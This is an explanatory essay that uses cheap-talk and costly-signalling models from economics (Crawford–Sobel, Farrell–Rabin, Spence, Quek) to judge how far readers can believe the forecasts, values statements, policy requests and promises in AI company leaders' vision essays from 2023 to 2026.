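# Reading AI Executives' Public Vision Essays as Costly Signals or Cheap Talk

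## What are AI leaders' vision essays, and what would it mean to believe them?

A vision essay is a long public text, signed by an AI company's leader, about the future of artificial intelligence and the company's part in it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has posted most of his on personal sites. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a site for his, while Mark Zuckerberg's appear on Meta's corporate pages. Zuckerberg's first was roughly 650 words long, while *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) covers one about thirty times as long.

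In Slashdot's *Why Are Big Tech CEOs Writing Long Manifestos About AI?*, an excerpt from the BBC traces the fashion, with a "perhaps", to the 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that Marc Andreessen published in 2023. Altman's first essay is some months older than that, and Andreessen invests in AI companies without running one. The main texts by people who do run them, along with two proposals from July 2026 that usually come up in the same conversation, are these:

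- February 2023: OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's first, sets out a policy of releasing stronger models step by step, so that society can adapt before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) arrives.
- 23 September 2024: Altman, in *The Intelligence Age*, argued that deep learning, given enough computing power, had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability.
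- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, sketched what could go right in the five to ten years after powerful AI appears, from curing diseases to reducing poverty.
- June 2025: Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that the takeoff toward superintelligence had already started and would feel manageable to the people living through it.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, proposed an AI for each person to direct, as against a central one that automates all valuable work.
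- January 2026: Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to the dangers of powerful AI and recommended limited rules while evidence for or against stronger ones comes in.
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, decided that the evidence had come in, and asked for binding regulation along the lines of aviation safety.
- 14 July 2026: Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a standards body led by the United States, on the model of the one through which American brokerages regulate themselves, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).
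- 24 July 2026: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia shared an open letter defending open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change; Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among its signers.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argued that spreading superintelligence widely, so that people and institutions check one another, is safer than concentrating it.
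- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models through a plan that starts with single companies and ends with global coordination.

Huang's letter is a borderline example of the genre, because it could include only what all 25 signatory companies would accept. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), from the same September, is also borderline, because Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and does not lead the company, though he does write about what it will do.

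### Four kinds of sentence

Besides a good deal of anecdote and argument, these essays contain mostly forecasts, statements of values, requests to government, and promises about the company's own conduct. The mix varies a lot between essays, and it matters because each kind of statement gives the reader something different to believe.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen in the world. *The Gentle Singularity* consists mostly of forecasts. Altman expected 2026 to bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" and thought 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. Readers can check these forecasts because they name years. His most famous forecast, from the year before, is less precise. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024) quotes it in full, beginning with "It is possible". A few thousand days could be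 six years or twelve, and the sentence would not be false if superintelligence never arrived, because it claims only that this is possible.

Statements of values describe what a company wants. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it wanted the benefits of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared". In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote for Meta, "We believe in putting this power in people's hands". Probably any AI company would endorse both statements. A statement of values is more informative when a rival would object to it. In his 2026 essay, for example, Zuckerberg argues that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, should mean serving each user's goals, and he accuses most other labs of using it to enforce "a centralized set of values".

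Requests to government are for laws, money, or restraint, and they make up most of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of large models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). He also wanted government to have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that fails. Under Hassabis's plan, as summarized in Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), labs would share new models with the standards body 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Zuckerberg mostly asked for fewer restrictions. He wanted Washington to loosen limits on training data and avoid delaying American releases, but also to keep export controls on chips.

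A promise commits the company itself. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, and that it was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Zuckerberg promised that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon". Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and OpenAI had already written in its 2023 essay that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential".

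These four promises are not equally firm. An outsider could find out whether evaluators have desks and passwords at Anthropic, and could see whether Meta releases a model, although the words "some" and "soon" mean that a single small model released after a year could count as keeping the promise. Because OpenAI's promise applies only "as needed", OpenAI can decide whether there is a need. And it is not obvious what would show that a company had failed to operate *as if* something were true.

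A proposal can also sound like an offer when it is a request for a rule. Zuckerberg proposed that frontier labs give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials could prepare for its abilities early. His essay never commits Meta to doing this if other labs don't, so he is asking for a rule that would bind all of them, including Meta. Amodei's plan explicitly separates the first step, which Anthropic takes alone, from the second and third, which depend on other companies and on governments.

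### How much of an essay is promise?

*The Future is for Everyone* is a good essay for counting sentences by type, since it has all four kinds and ends with a list of commitments. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* gives the essay's length as 6,542 words. By a rough tally, thirteen sentences commit Meta to some conduct of its own, and they make up about 350 words, or around 5 percent of the essay.

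Five of the thirteen only state a direction of effort, such as a plan to "focus heavily on alignment", and it would be difficult to catch Meta breaking them. The other eight name something that an outsider could later find present or missing:

- free versions of Meta's AI
- an auction to set prices for people who want more computing power
- a fund for communities near data centers
- restoring more water than the company uses by 2030
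- a goal of restoring twice the water used in dry areas
- a private mode that even Meta cannot see into
- the open-source releases
- a power for Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release against them

Only the first water pledge has a year on it.

The share of the essay made up of promises depends on how one classifies its run of "Everyone will have" sentences, which cover a personal agent, a tutor, and tools to start a business. They are worded as forecasts, but Zuckerberg introduces them as things Meta is building. Counting them as promises gives a share closer to 9 percent, and under either count promises make up less than a tenth of the text.

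Zuckerberg's promises also do not cover advertising. PPC Land points out that his essay never uses the word, although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in revenue in a single quarter. He promises free AI for billions of people and agents that serve the user's goals and not Meta's, but he does not say whether advertisers will pay for the free versions.

Such shares vary between essays. *The Gentle Singularity* contains almost no promises, while *We Must Pace the Frontier* makes one near the top, in bold type, and builds its plan around it. Counting promises is only a start, because one firm promise can be more informative than a dozen vague ones.

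### Senders, receivers and the price of a statement

Economists who study communication call the party that makes a statement the *sender*, and the party that must decide what to believe and do about it the *receiver*. Here the sender is the leader and the company behind him. An essay has many receivers with different decisions to make, such as a legislator weighing a bill or an engineer weighing a job offer. Wahba (2026), in *Tech CEOs are writing 6,500-word manifestos. Who's actually reading?*, suspects that the real audience is narrower, "a closed loop of founders, investors and the reporters who cover them".

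The sender's *type* is whatever the sender knows about itself and the receiver does not. For example, an imaginary company called Careful would delay a profitable model for six months if its safety tests went badly, while another, called Hasty, would release the model anyway. The two look the same from outside in an ordinary year, when the tests go well. The receiver wants to know which is which before the tests go badly.

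Suppose each company publishes the sentence "We take safety extremely seriously." It costs Hasty no more than it costs Careful, and no one will fine or sue either of them over it. Economists call this *cheap talk*, a statement that costs the sender nothing to make and carries no penalty if it turns out false or the sender abandons it. When both types send the same message, economists say they *pool*, and the receiver learns nothing from it. Huang's letter is a real example of pooling. Its signers include Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026) adds that Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, shared it on social media. Since they all praise open weights, readers can't tell from the praise which of the companies would release the weights of its own best model.

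Now suppose Careful lets outside evaluators watch its training runs and report what they see. Hasty could do the same, but it expects to cut corners and the evaluators could report that, so the arrangement would hurt Hasty more than Careful. A *costly signal* is a statement or act like this, which hurts a sender of the wrong type more than one of the right type. If the difference is large enough, Careful sends the signal and Hasty doesn't, so the types *separate*.

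A costly signal is evidence of sincerity only if it is harder to send for someone who doesn't mean it. Writing 20,000 words takes a busy executive a long time, but it takes just as long whether or not he means them. When Amodei published his policy essay, Anthropic also released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for job displacement. He wrote that the company intended to back both with substantial funds, and called them "first steps to signal our seriousness". But a company that wanted the same laws because they would burden its competitors might spend just as much. The spending suggests that Anthropic wants the laws, but it doesn't by itself show whether the motive is public spirit or self-interest.

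Most essays mix cheap talk with costly signals. The same page can contain one statement that carries no consequences for the executive and another that would be damaging to go back on, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole essay is cheap talk. The formal theory defines both terms precisely and shows that cheap talk is sometimes informative.

### Sincerity, truth and follow-through

Someone who asks "Do you believe him?" about one of these essays could be asking at least three things: whether the writer believes what he wrote, whether it is true, and whether the company will act on it. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

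Amodei distinguished sincerity from accuracy himself in 2024. He called his predictions radical and said that he meant them "earnestly and sincerely", but in the next sentence he acknowledged that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong". A reader who was certain of his sincerity would still need to check his claims about biology. An executive could also promote a predicted date that he privately doubts and turn out, by luck, to be right.

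Whether a company will follow through is a separate question from whether it is sincere. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 blog post, compared Altman's first essay to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement on climate change, in which the company expresses no regret, has no plan to stop drilling, and intends to handle everything very well later. The post asks whether such a company would be lying, and whether profits would incline even honest executives to keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes. In that case, the drilling could continue without anyone telling a lie. The worry closely fits one passage of Altman's essay, where OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for releasing models if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but gave no measure of when that would be.

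The comparison is a little unfair to the essay as a whole. Altman also pointed to existing arrangements, including a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit board that could override commercial interests. Readers in 2023 could check those without judging anyone's sincerity, though a company can later change its structure.

An executive's sincerity is also an imperfect guide to follow-through because one person writes the essay and an organization has to carry it out. How much control the executive has over the organization varies by company. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", so his intentions matter a lot there as long as he holds them. Hassabis runs a laboratory inside Google and answers to its management. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Amodei describes as a check on the company. A sincere chief executive may lose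 an argument with the board or change his mind when a competitor pulls ahead, and an insincere one may keep a promise because the consequences of breaking it would be too serious.

Believing an essay means different things for different sentences. Believing Altman's forecasts means expecting certain machines by certain years, and it requires no opinion about OpenAI's character. Believing a statement of values means expecting the company to favor a particular goal when two of its goals conflict. If Amodei's requests are sincere, Anthropic should still support strict testing when an actual bill would delay one of its own models. Believing his promise about evaluators means expecting them to have full access even in a year when their findings embarrass the company.

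## Can a statement that costs nothing to make still be informative?

It can, if the sender and the receiver want similar enough things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows how able she is, and an employer, Rayco, which doesn't. In the first example, able people enjoy a demanding job and find an easy one boring, while less able people find the demanding job stressful and the easy one manageable. Sally therefore tells Rayco the truth even without a penalty for lying, because a lie would put her in a job she dislikes. In the second example, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job and will claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco then learns nothing by asking her.

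A forecast in a vision essay probably falls somewhere between these examples. An AI company's leader may want readers to know roughly how fast the technology is moving, but prefer that they err on the fast side. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a receiver can learn from a sender like this.

### A sender with a small bias

In the standard version of their model, the sender knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. He sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number *a* as her action. The receiver loses (*a* − *t*)², so she wants *a* to equal *t*. The sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so he wants *a* to be higher than *t* by *b*, his bias. Both know *b*. The message is cheap talk because it appears in neither formula.

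To apply this to an essay, suppose an AI milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and the leader privately knows when. Let *t* = 0 mean ten years from now and *t* = 1 mean today. A bias of 0.05 means he wants readers to plan for a date six months earlier than the true one.

A leader who wants readers to think a milestone is slightly closer than he believes it is can't credibly tell them the exact date. If they took his dates at face value, he would write "four and a half years" when he knew it was five. Readers would learn to add six months, so he would write "four", and so on. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, he may still be able to tell them something. If readers recognize only a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration available may be larger than the one he wants, so he may prefer the accurate message.

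Suppose, then, that each message only tells readers which interval *t* lies in. On hearing that it lies between *x* and *y*, the receiver's best action is the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2. The sender must not want to name a neighboring interval instead, and this condition is tightest for a sender whose *t* lies exactly on a boundary between two intervals. He has to be indifferent between them, so his ideal action must be halfway between their midpoints. Call the boundary *t*₁, the one below it *t*₀ and the one above it *t*₂:

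*t*₁ + *b* = ½ [(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2]

Rearranging gives

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, the number of different messages can't exceed the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

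With a bias of 0.05, at most three intervals fit, since three require 0.6 and four would require 1.2. From lowest to highest, their lengths are about 0.13 (0.4/3), 0.33 and 0.53, so the cuts come at about 0.13 and 0.47.

| True value of *t* | Years until the milestone | What readers plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 8.7 to 10 | 9.3 years |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 5.3 to 8.7 | 7 years |
| 0.47 to 1 | 0 to 5.3 | 2.7 years |

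Suppose a leader knows that the milestone is 5.5 years away but would like readers to plan for 5. If he names the range that contains the true date, they plan for 7, two years later than he wants. If he exaggerates by naming an earlier range, they plan for 2.7, which is 2.3 years too early for him, so he tells the truth.

"Not for a long time" covers a fairly narrow interval, because it goes against the leader's bias, while "soon" covers more than half the range. Even so, the three messages cut readers' average squared error by about 81 percent compared with no message.

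A larger bias quickly destroys this. At 0.125, or fifteen months in the example, only two messages survive, with the cut at *t* = 0.25. At 0.25 two intervals would need exactly 1, which leaves nothing for the lowest, so the only "message" is that *t* lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Readers knew that already. A leader who wants them to be wrong by two and a half years out of ten can therefore tell them nothing by cheap talk alone. (The proof in the original article contained some incorrect statements, for which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, supplied a correct version. The theorem itself stands.)

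These numbers are an upper limit, because communication can always fail completely. In what economists call a *babbling* equilibrium, readers ignore every message, so the sender may as well write anything, which gives readers good reason to ignore him. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but consider this outcome absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

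Real leaders also don't know the date, and readers don't know exactly how biased the leaders are. Altman's "few thousand days" is about as coarse as the messages in the table, but he could have chosen a vague phrase because he was unsure, rather than for the reason in the model.

### When every sender wants the same response

The three messages in the table are informative because different senders want different things. A leader who knows that the milestone is nine years away doesn't want readers to plan for next month. When companies make claims about their character, they often all want the same thing. Careful and Hasty, the two imaginary companies from the previous section, both want as much trust as they can get, so both use whichever sentence about safety earns the most trust.

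In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) prove a result of this kind for two hostile groups. Each group is either normal, and keeps the peace if sufficiently reassured, or bad, and always fights. Before they act, a member of one group can send a cheap-talk message to a member of the other. Both normal and bad senders do better when the other side holds back, so they all prefer whichever message makes that most likely. Every equilibrium is therefore "babbling", meaning the receiver learns nothing from the message about which type the sender is.

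They then attach a very small cost to the peaceful message, lowest for normal senders who have had a good experience of the other side and highest for bad senders. They report that this restores some information, with the receiver sometimes cooperating after a peaceful message and never after a hostile one. The argument looks incomplete when the costs are tiny, because the receiver would then cooperate so rarely that even a normal sender would prefer to fight, and a receiver who expected a fight wouldn't cooperate at all. But a model of lying, discussed below, gives firmer support to the general idea that modest costs can restore information when they fall more heavily on senders who mislead.

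### Promises and shared interests

The Sally examples are about a fact she already knows, but a sender can also make promises about what they will do later. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for such promises. A promise is *self-signaling* if the sender wants people to believe it only when it is true, and *self-committing* if the sender has a reason to keep it once people believe it. "I'm going to the Italian place" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together and don't much mind where.

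A pledge to slow down AI development is harder to believe. If each lab would rather race whatever the others do, the pledge fails both tests, as promises do in the prisoner's dilemma. But each lab may prefer to slow down if its rivals do too, which would resemble the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the hunter who made it gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by hunting rabbits. It isn't self-signaling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also gains when the partner hunts stag, getting 8 instead of 7.

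The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that for this reason no one should believe the promise. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal. Rivals could doubt Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on Aumann's grounds, because a lab that meant to race would also like its competitors to slow down. The step that Anthropic takes alone, giving evaluators access, doesn't depend on rivals believing him.

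Of an essay's readers, recruits probably share the most interests with the leader. An engineer who joins for the safety work and finds little of it may quit, which also hurts the company. A statement about what the company works on is therefore a bit like Sally's answer in the first example. The leader shares fewer interests with investors, regulators and the public, because their good opinion helps the company whether or not it is deserved. Some errors would still hurt both sides, such as a law based on a serious misunderstanding of what the models can do.

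### One essay, several audiences

A vision essay reaches all of these readers at once, which can make it more believable than a private conversation with any of them. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a sender with one secret, which can take two values, and two receivers who each choose between two actions. In private, the sender is credible to a receiver only if, for both values of the secret, the sender does at least as well when that receiver believes the truth as when she believes the opposite. In public, this only has to hold for the sender's total payoff across the two receivers.

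Suppose a company's next model is either strong or weak, and its leader wants investors to think it is strong and regulators to think it is weak. If the model is strong, convincing investors of that is worth 5 to the company and the extra regulation costs 2, so telling everyone the truth is better by 3 than telling everyone it is weak. If the model is weak, convincing investors that it is strong is worth only 2, since they will find out when it is released, and the extra regulation costs 4, so telling everyone the truth is better by 2. In private meetings, the leader would tell investors "strong" and regulators "weak" in either case, so neither should believe him. In a public essay, he has to tell both audiences the same thing, and since the truth then serves him best, both can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, and their example is a company that wants a high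 bond rating from one audience and low wage demands from another.

The example works only because the stakes depend on how strong the model is. If the gain from hype were always 5 and the loss from regulation always 2, the leader would always call the model strong, and readers would learn nothing from the essay even though the leader still had opposite temptations.

A second audience can also prevent honest communication with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. A leader who would honestly describe a model's weaknesses to a government official in private may not do so in an essay that investors also read. A sender may also prefer to tell neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay with the firm as long as they have a fair chance of getting it. The boss keeps both by revealing nothing. An essay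 that is vague about open weights could similarly keep developers hoping for a release and officials hoping that there won't be one.

Whether mutual discipline applies to an AI leader depends on the claim. Saying that the models are powerful may please investors and alarm regulators, so the leader has reasons both to overstate and to understate their power. But regulators, recruits and the public all like to hear that a company is careful, so addressing all three adds no discipline. The leader can also tell investors something different in a meeting. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment with one sender and several receivers, found clear evidence that adding an audience changes how the sender and a receiver communicate. Subjects also conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it allows only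 uninformative messages.

### Repeated dealings

In all of the models so far, the sender speaks once. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender benefits from giving accurate information for a while, because this builds a reputation, but may later gain by using that reputation to deceive. In later models of this kind, according to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the sender usually builds trust first and then destroys it by exploiting it.

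AI leaders deal repeatedly with their readers. Amodei published four of the essays listed earlier within two years, and some forecasts, such as those in Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, are for specific years. Investors and reporters who follow a company can compare its leader's forecasts with what happens. A leader who expects to need their trust again has some reason to be accurate, especially about claims they can soon check.

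A leader's track record protects readers less when the stakes rise sharply. A patient dishonest leader would build the same record on small matters as an honest one. That record is most valuable to the dishonest leader when a very large decision arrives, such as whether an extremely profitable model is safe to release. Readers also can't add a promise to the record if it is never clear when it must be kept, as with OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling "as needed".

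### A dislike of lying

Many people dislike lying even when no one will catch them. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added this dislike to Crawford and Sobel's model as a penalty equal to *k* times the square of the gap between the sender's claim and the truth. Strictly speaking, the model then no longer describes cheap talk. The penalty can represent conscience, the effort of falsifying evidence, or the risk of an audit. Credulous readers have a similar effect because they take exaggerated claims literally and may overreact.

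Kartik shows that when lying carries a penalty, talk remains informative for any bias below *k* + 0.25, whereas without the penalty a bias of 0.25 or more makes it useless. Talk is never fully informative, though, and almost everyone exaggerates. In the ten-year example, take a bias of two and a half years and *k* = 1, which means that a lie of a given size bothers the leader as much as an equally large error in readers' plans. Kartik's equations then imply that a leader who knows the milestone is five years away will write that it is about 2.6 years away. Readers expect this and correctly work back to five. The leader can't stop exaggerating, because readers would discount an honest "five years" to something much later. Every leader who knows the milestone is less than about 3.4 years away makes the strongest possible claim, that it has arrived, so readers can't tell these leaders apart.

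A sender's dislike of lying matters less when the sender can be vague. In an extension of Kartik's model, a statement that covers a range of values is a lie only if the truth is outside the range, so a sender who dislikes lying minds a vague statement that includes the truth no more than an exact one. Receivers respond by treating the value in the range least flattering to the sender as the true one. By that rule, readers should take Zuckerberg's promise to release "some" open models "soon" to mean one small model, released late.

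An AI leader may well dislike lying, especially when his readers include employees who know the facts. This would make his exact statements about the present, such as a model's score on a test, more informative. It does little for forecasts, where he can sincerely believe the convenient answer, or for vague words like "seriously".

### What people do in experiments

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Sobel and Crawford's theory in a laboratory. A sender learned a secret number, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and could send any of these numbers, or a group of them, as a message. The receiver then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned 110 points if she matched the secret number, and fewer the further her choice was from it. The sender earned the most if the receiver's choice exceeded the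 secret number by *d*, which Cai and Wang set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

If the players communicate as well as the theory allows, the correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice should fall from 1 at the smallest conflict to 0.87, then 0.71, and finally 0 when *d* is 4. As predicted, subjects conveyed less information as the conflict grew. But even when *d* was 4, the messages contained some information about the secret number, and receivers still relied on them. Without any information, the secret number would have averaged 5 after the message "5". It averaged 3.25, and was 1 in about 44 percent of cases and 5 in about 29 percent.

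These percentages suggest two sorts of sender. Some apparently told the truth, while others reported a secret of 1 as 5, the number they would want a trusting receiver to believe. Consistent exaggeration is informative because a receiver who expects it can subtract it. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their subjects by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. At the lowest level, senders always told the truth and receivers always believed them. Average earnings were still close to what the theory predicts. In a session of 31 rounds, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that experience moved subjects toward the theory.

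Later experiments have produced broadly similar results. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found that subjects in Taiwan also overcommunicated in a related five-number game, although results from a simpler three-number game were closer to the theory. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such work and reports good support for the prediction that conflict of interest reduces the information conveyed, but little or none for the predicted intervals. Economists still disagree about what causes overcommunication. Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast explanations based on preferences, such as a taste for honesty, with those based on limited strategic thinking.

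The distinction matters for vision essays because a preference for honesty might carry over from laboratory subjects to executives, while limited strategic thinking probably carries over less well. An executive has months to draft an essay and advisers to check each sentence. Readers may have only a few minutes, and could easily be as trusting as Cai and Wang's receivers.

Competition between senders can make their messages less informative. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private motives send messages to one receiver at the same time. Both senders exaggerated, and they did so more as they gained experience, until communication broke down. Readers of AI essays are in a similar position when several companies' leaders forecast the same technology and each has private reasons to want a particular response.

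## What makes a public statement a costly signal?

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education to show why a signal has to be more costly for the people it is meant to screen out. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much schooling they have. Even if schooling teaches nothing useful for the job, the employer can learn something about productivity from it, as long as less productive people find it harder to get through. If everyone found it equally hard, everyone would respond to the wages on offer by getting the same amount, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

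In Spence's numerical example, members of one group produce 1 for the employer and members of the other produce 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive person *y* and a more productive person *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive person who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive person ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, whereas everyone would meet a requirement of 0.8 and no one would meet one of 2.5.

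Within that range, a costlier signal is no more informative. A requirement of 1.1 already separates the groups perfectly. Raising it to 1.9 gives the employer no more information but increases the productive group's costs from 0.55 to 0.95.

Spence adds that a signal can be informative about some jobs and not others, because its cost may depend on one ability and not on another. A detailed essay about biology is hard to write without knowing biology, so it is some evidence that the executive, or someone on his staff, understands the subject. But it is no harder to write for an executive who would release an unsafe model than for one who would not.

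### A promise with a penalty

Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to each of the two imaginary AI companies, Careful and Hasty, and that publishing an essay about safety costs either one 0.1. If readers believed such essays, each company would gain 9.9 by publishing one, so both would publish and readers would learn nothing.

Now suppose the essay contains a promise, and a company that breaks it loses 12 through a lawsuit, resignations or lost trust. Careful breaks 10 percent of its promises, because even a well-run company gets surprised, while Hasty breaks 90 percent. Careful therefore expects to lose 1.2 from promising, and Hasty 10.8. Since being believed is worth 10, only Careful makes the promise.

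This works only if people notice when a company breaks its word. If half of the breaches go unnoticed, Hasty expects to lose only 5.4, less than it gains by promising, so it promises too. Deterring Hasty would require either a detection rate above about 93 percent or, with half the breaches still unnoticed, a penalty above about 22. Careful would still gain from promising at that higher penalty, as it would at any penalty below 200.

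Readers who understand this will trust the promise less. If they start out thinking the two types are equally common, and the value of a promise is proportional to their confidence in it, then Hasty makes the promise about 85 percent of the time, and hearing it raises readers' confidence that they are dealing with Careful from 50 to only 54 percent.

A larger reward for being believed has a similar effect. If that reward is 11 instead of 10, Hasty makes the promise even when readers notice every breach. So a penalty that kept careless companies honest when the industry was small may no longer do so once public trust is worth more to them. Vague wording also helps Hasty, because it brings the expected penalty close to zero for both types.

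The example assumes that the penalty doesn't change how the companies behave, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose Hasty takes more care once it has promised and breaks its word only half the time. It then expects to lose only 6, so it makes the promise. Readers can't tell it from Careful, but they still get a company that keeps its promise half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

### Four ways to pay

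The political scientist James Fearon brought these ideas into the study of war in 1997. A government that threatens to fight has to convince its adversary that it isn't bluffing, and Fearon described two ways to do it. It can *tie its hands*, for example with a public threat that will embarrass it only if it backs down. Or it can *sink costs* by spending money it won't get back whatever happens.

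Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two methods differ in two respects: when the sender pays, and whether the price depends on what the sender does later. That leaves two further combinations, which Quek named *installment costs* and *reducible costs*. Here are all four with an example from AI:

| | Same price whatever the sender does later | Price depends on what the sender does later |
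|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | *Sunk cost*: a company donates money to independent safety researchers | *Reducible cost*: a company builds a large testing laboratory, which makes its promise to test every model cheaper to keep |
| **Sender pays later** | *Installment cost*: a company takes on years of fixed payments for an outside evaluation team | *Tied-hands cost*: a company promises to publish the evaluators' findings by a certain date and loses trust if it doesn't |

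Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. In Quek's simplest example of a reducible cost, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel has already packed. Packing took some effort, but they would have had to do it anyway if they were serious about leaving.

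A weakness of installment costs is that the sender may stop incurring them. Anthropic's September 2026 promise to give evaluators ongoing access partly relies on an installment cost, because the access will take staff time every year. But Anthropic could end the access, so the promise also relies on a tied-hands cost, the embarrassment of revoking that access.

The table sorts costs by timing and by whether they depend on later conduct, not by whether they meet Spence's condition. Tied-hands and reducible costs tend to meet it, because a sender who expects to break its word also expects to face the penalty or lose the money it put down. Sunk and installment costs can be the same for both types, in which case they separate the types only if the right type gains more from being believed. If trust were worth 10 to Careful and 6 to Hasty, only Careful would donate 8 to earn it. Such a difference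 is plausible in Fearon's setting, because a government that cares more about a territory will give up more to keep it. It is less clear for AI companies, since careful and careless ones both gain customers and friendly regulators from being trusted.

### Do people respond to costs as the theory expects?

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, X had already paid and couldn't recover the money whether or not it carried out the threat. In the reducible-cost version, X would get back the full amount if it carried out the threat.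 People then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Average credibility score | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a small cost didn't make the threat more credible. Scores fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs did make the threat more credible than a free one. For installment costs, the difference between 0 and 10 could also be due to chance, and Quek suggests that people discount future payments. With reducible costs, however, credibility rose by about 0.9 at each step.

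A cost of 0 should mean the same thing in every version, yet the scores in that column range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording evidently affected the scores, so comparing them along a row is safer than comparing them down a column. Scores in the reducible-cost row rise steeply partly because they start low. At a cost of 10, the reducible-cost score is almost the same as the tied-hands score.

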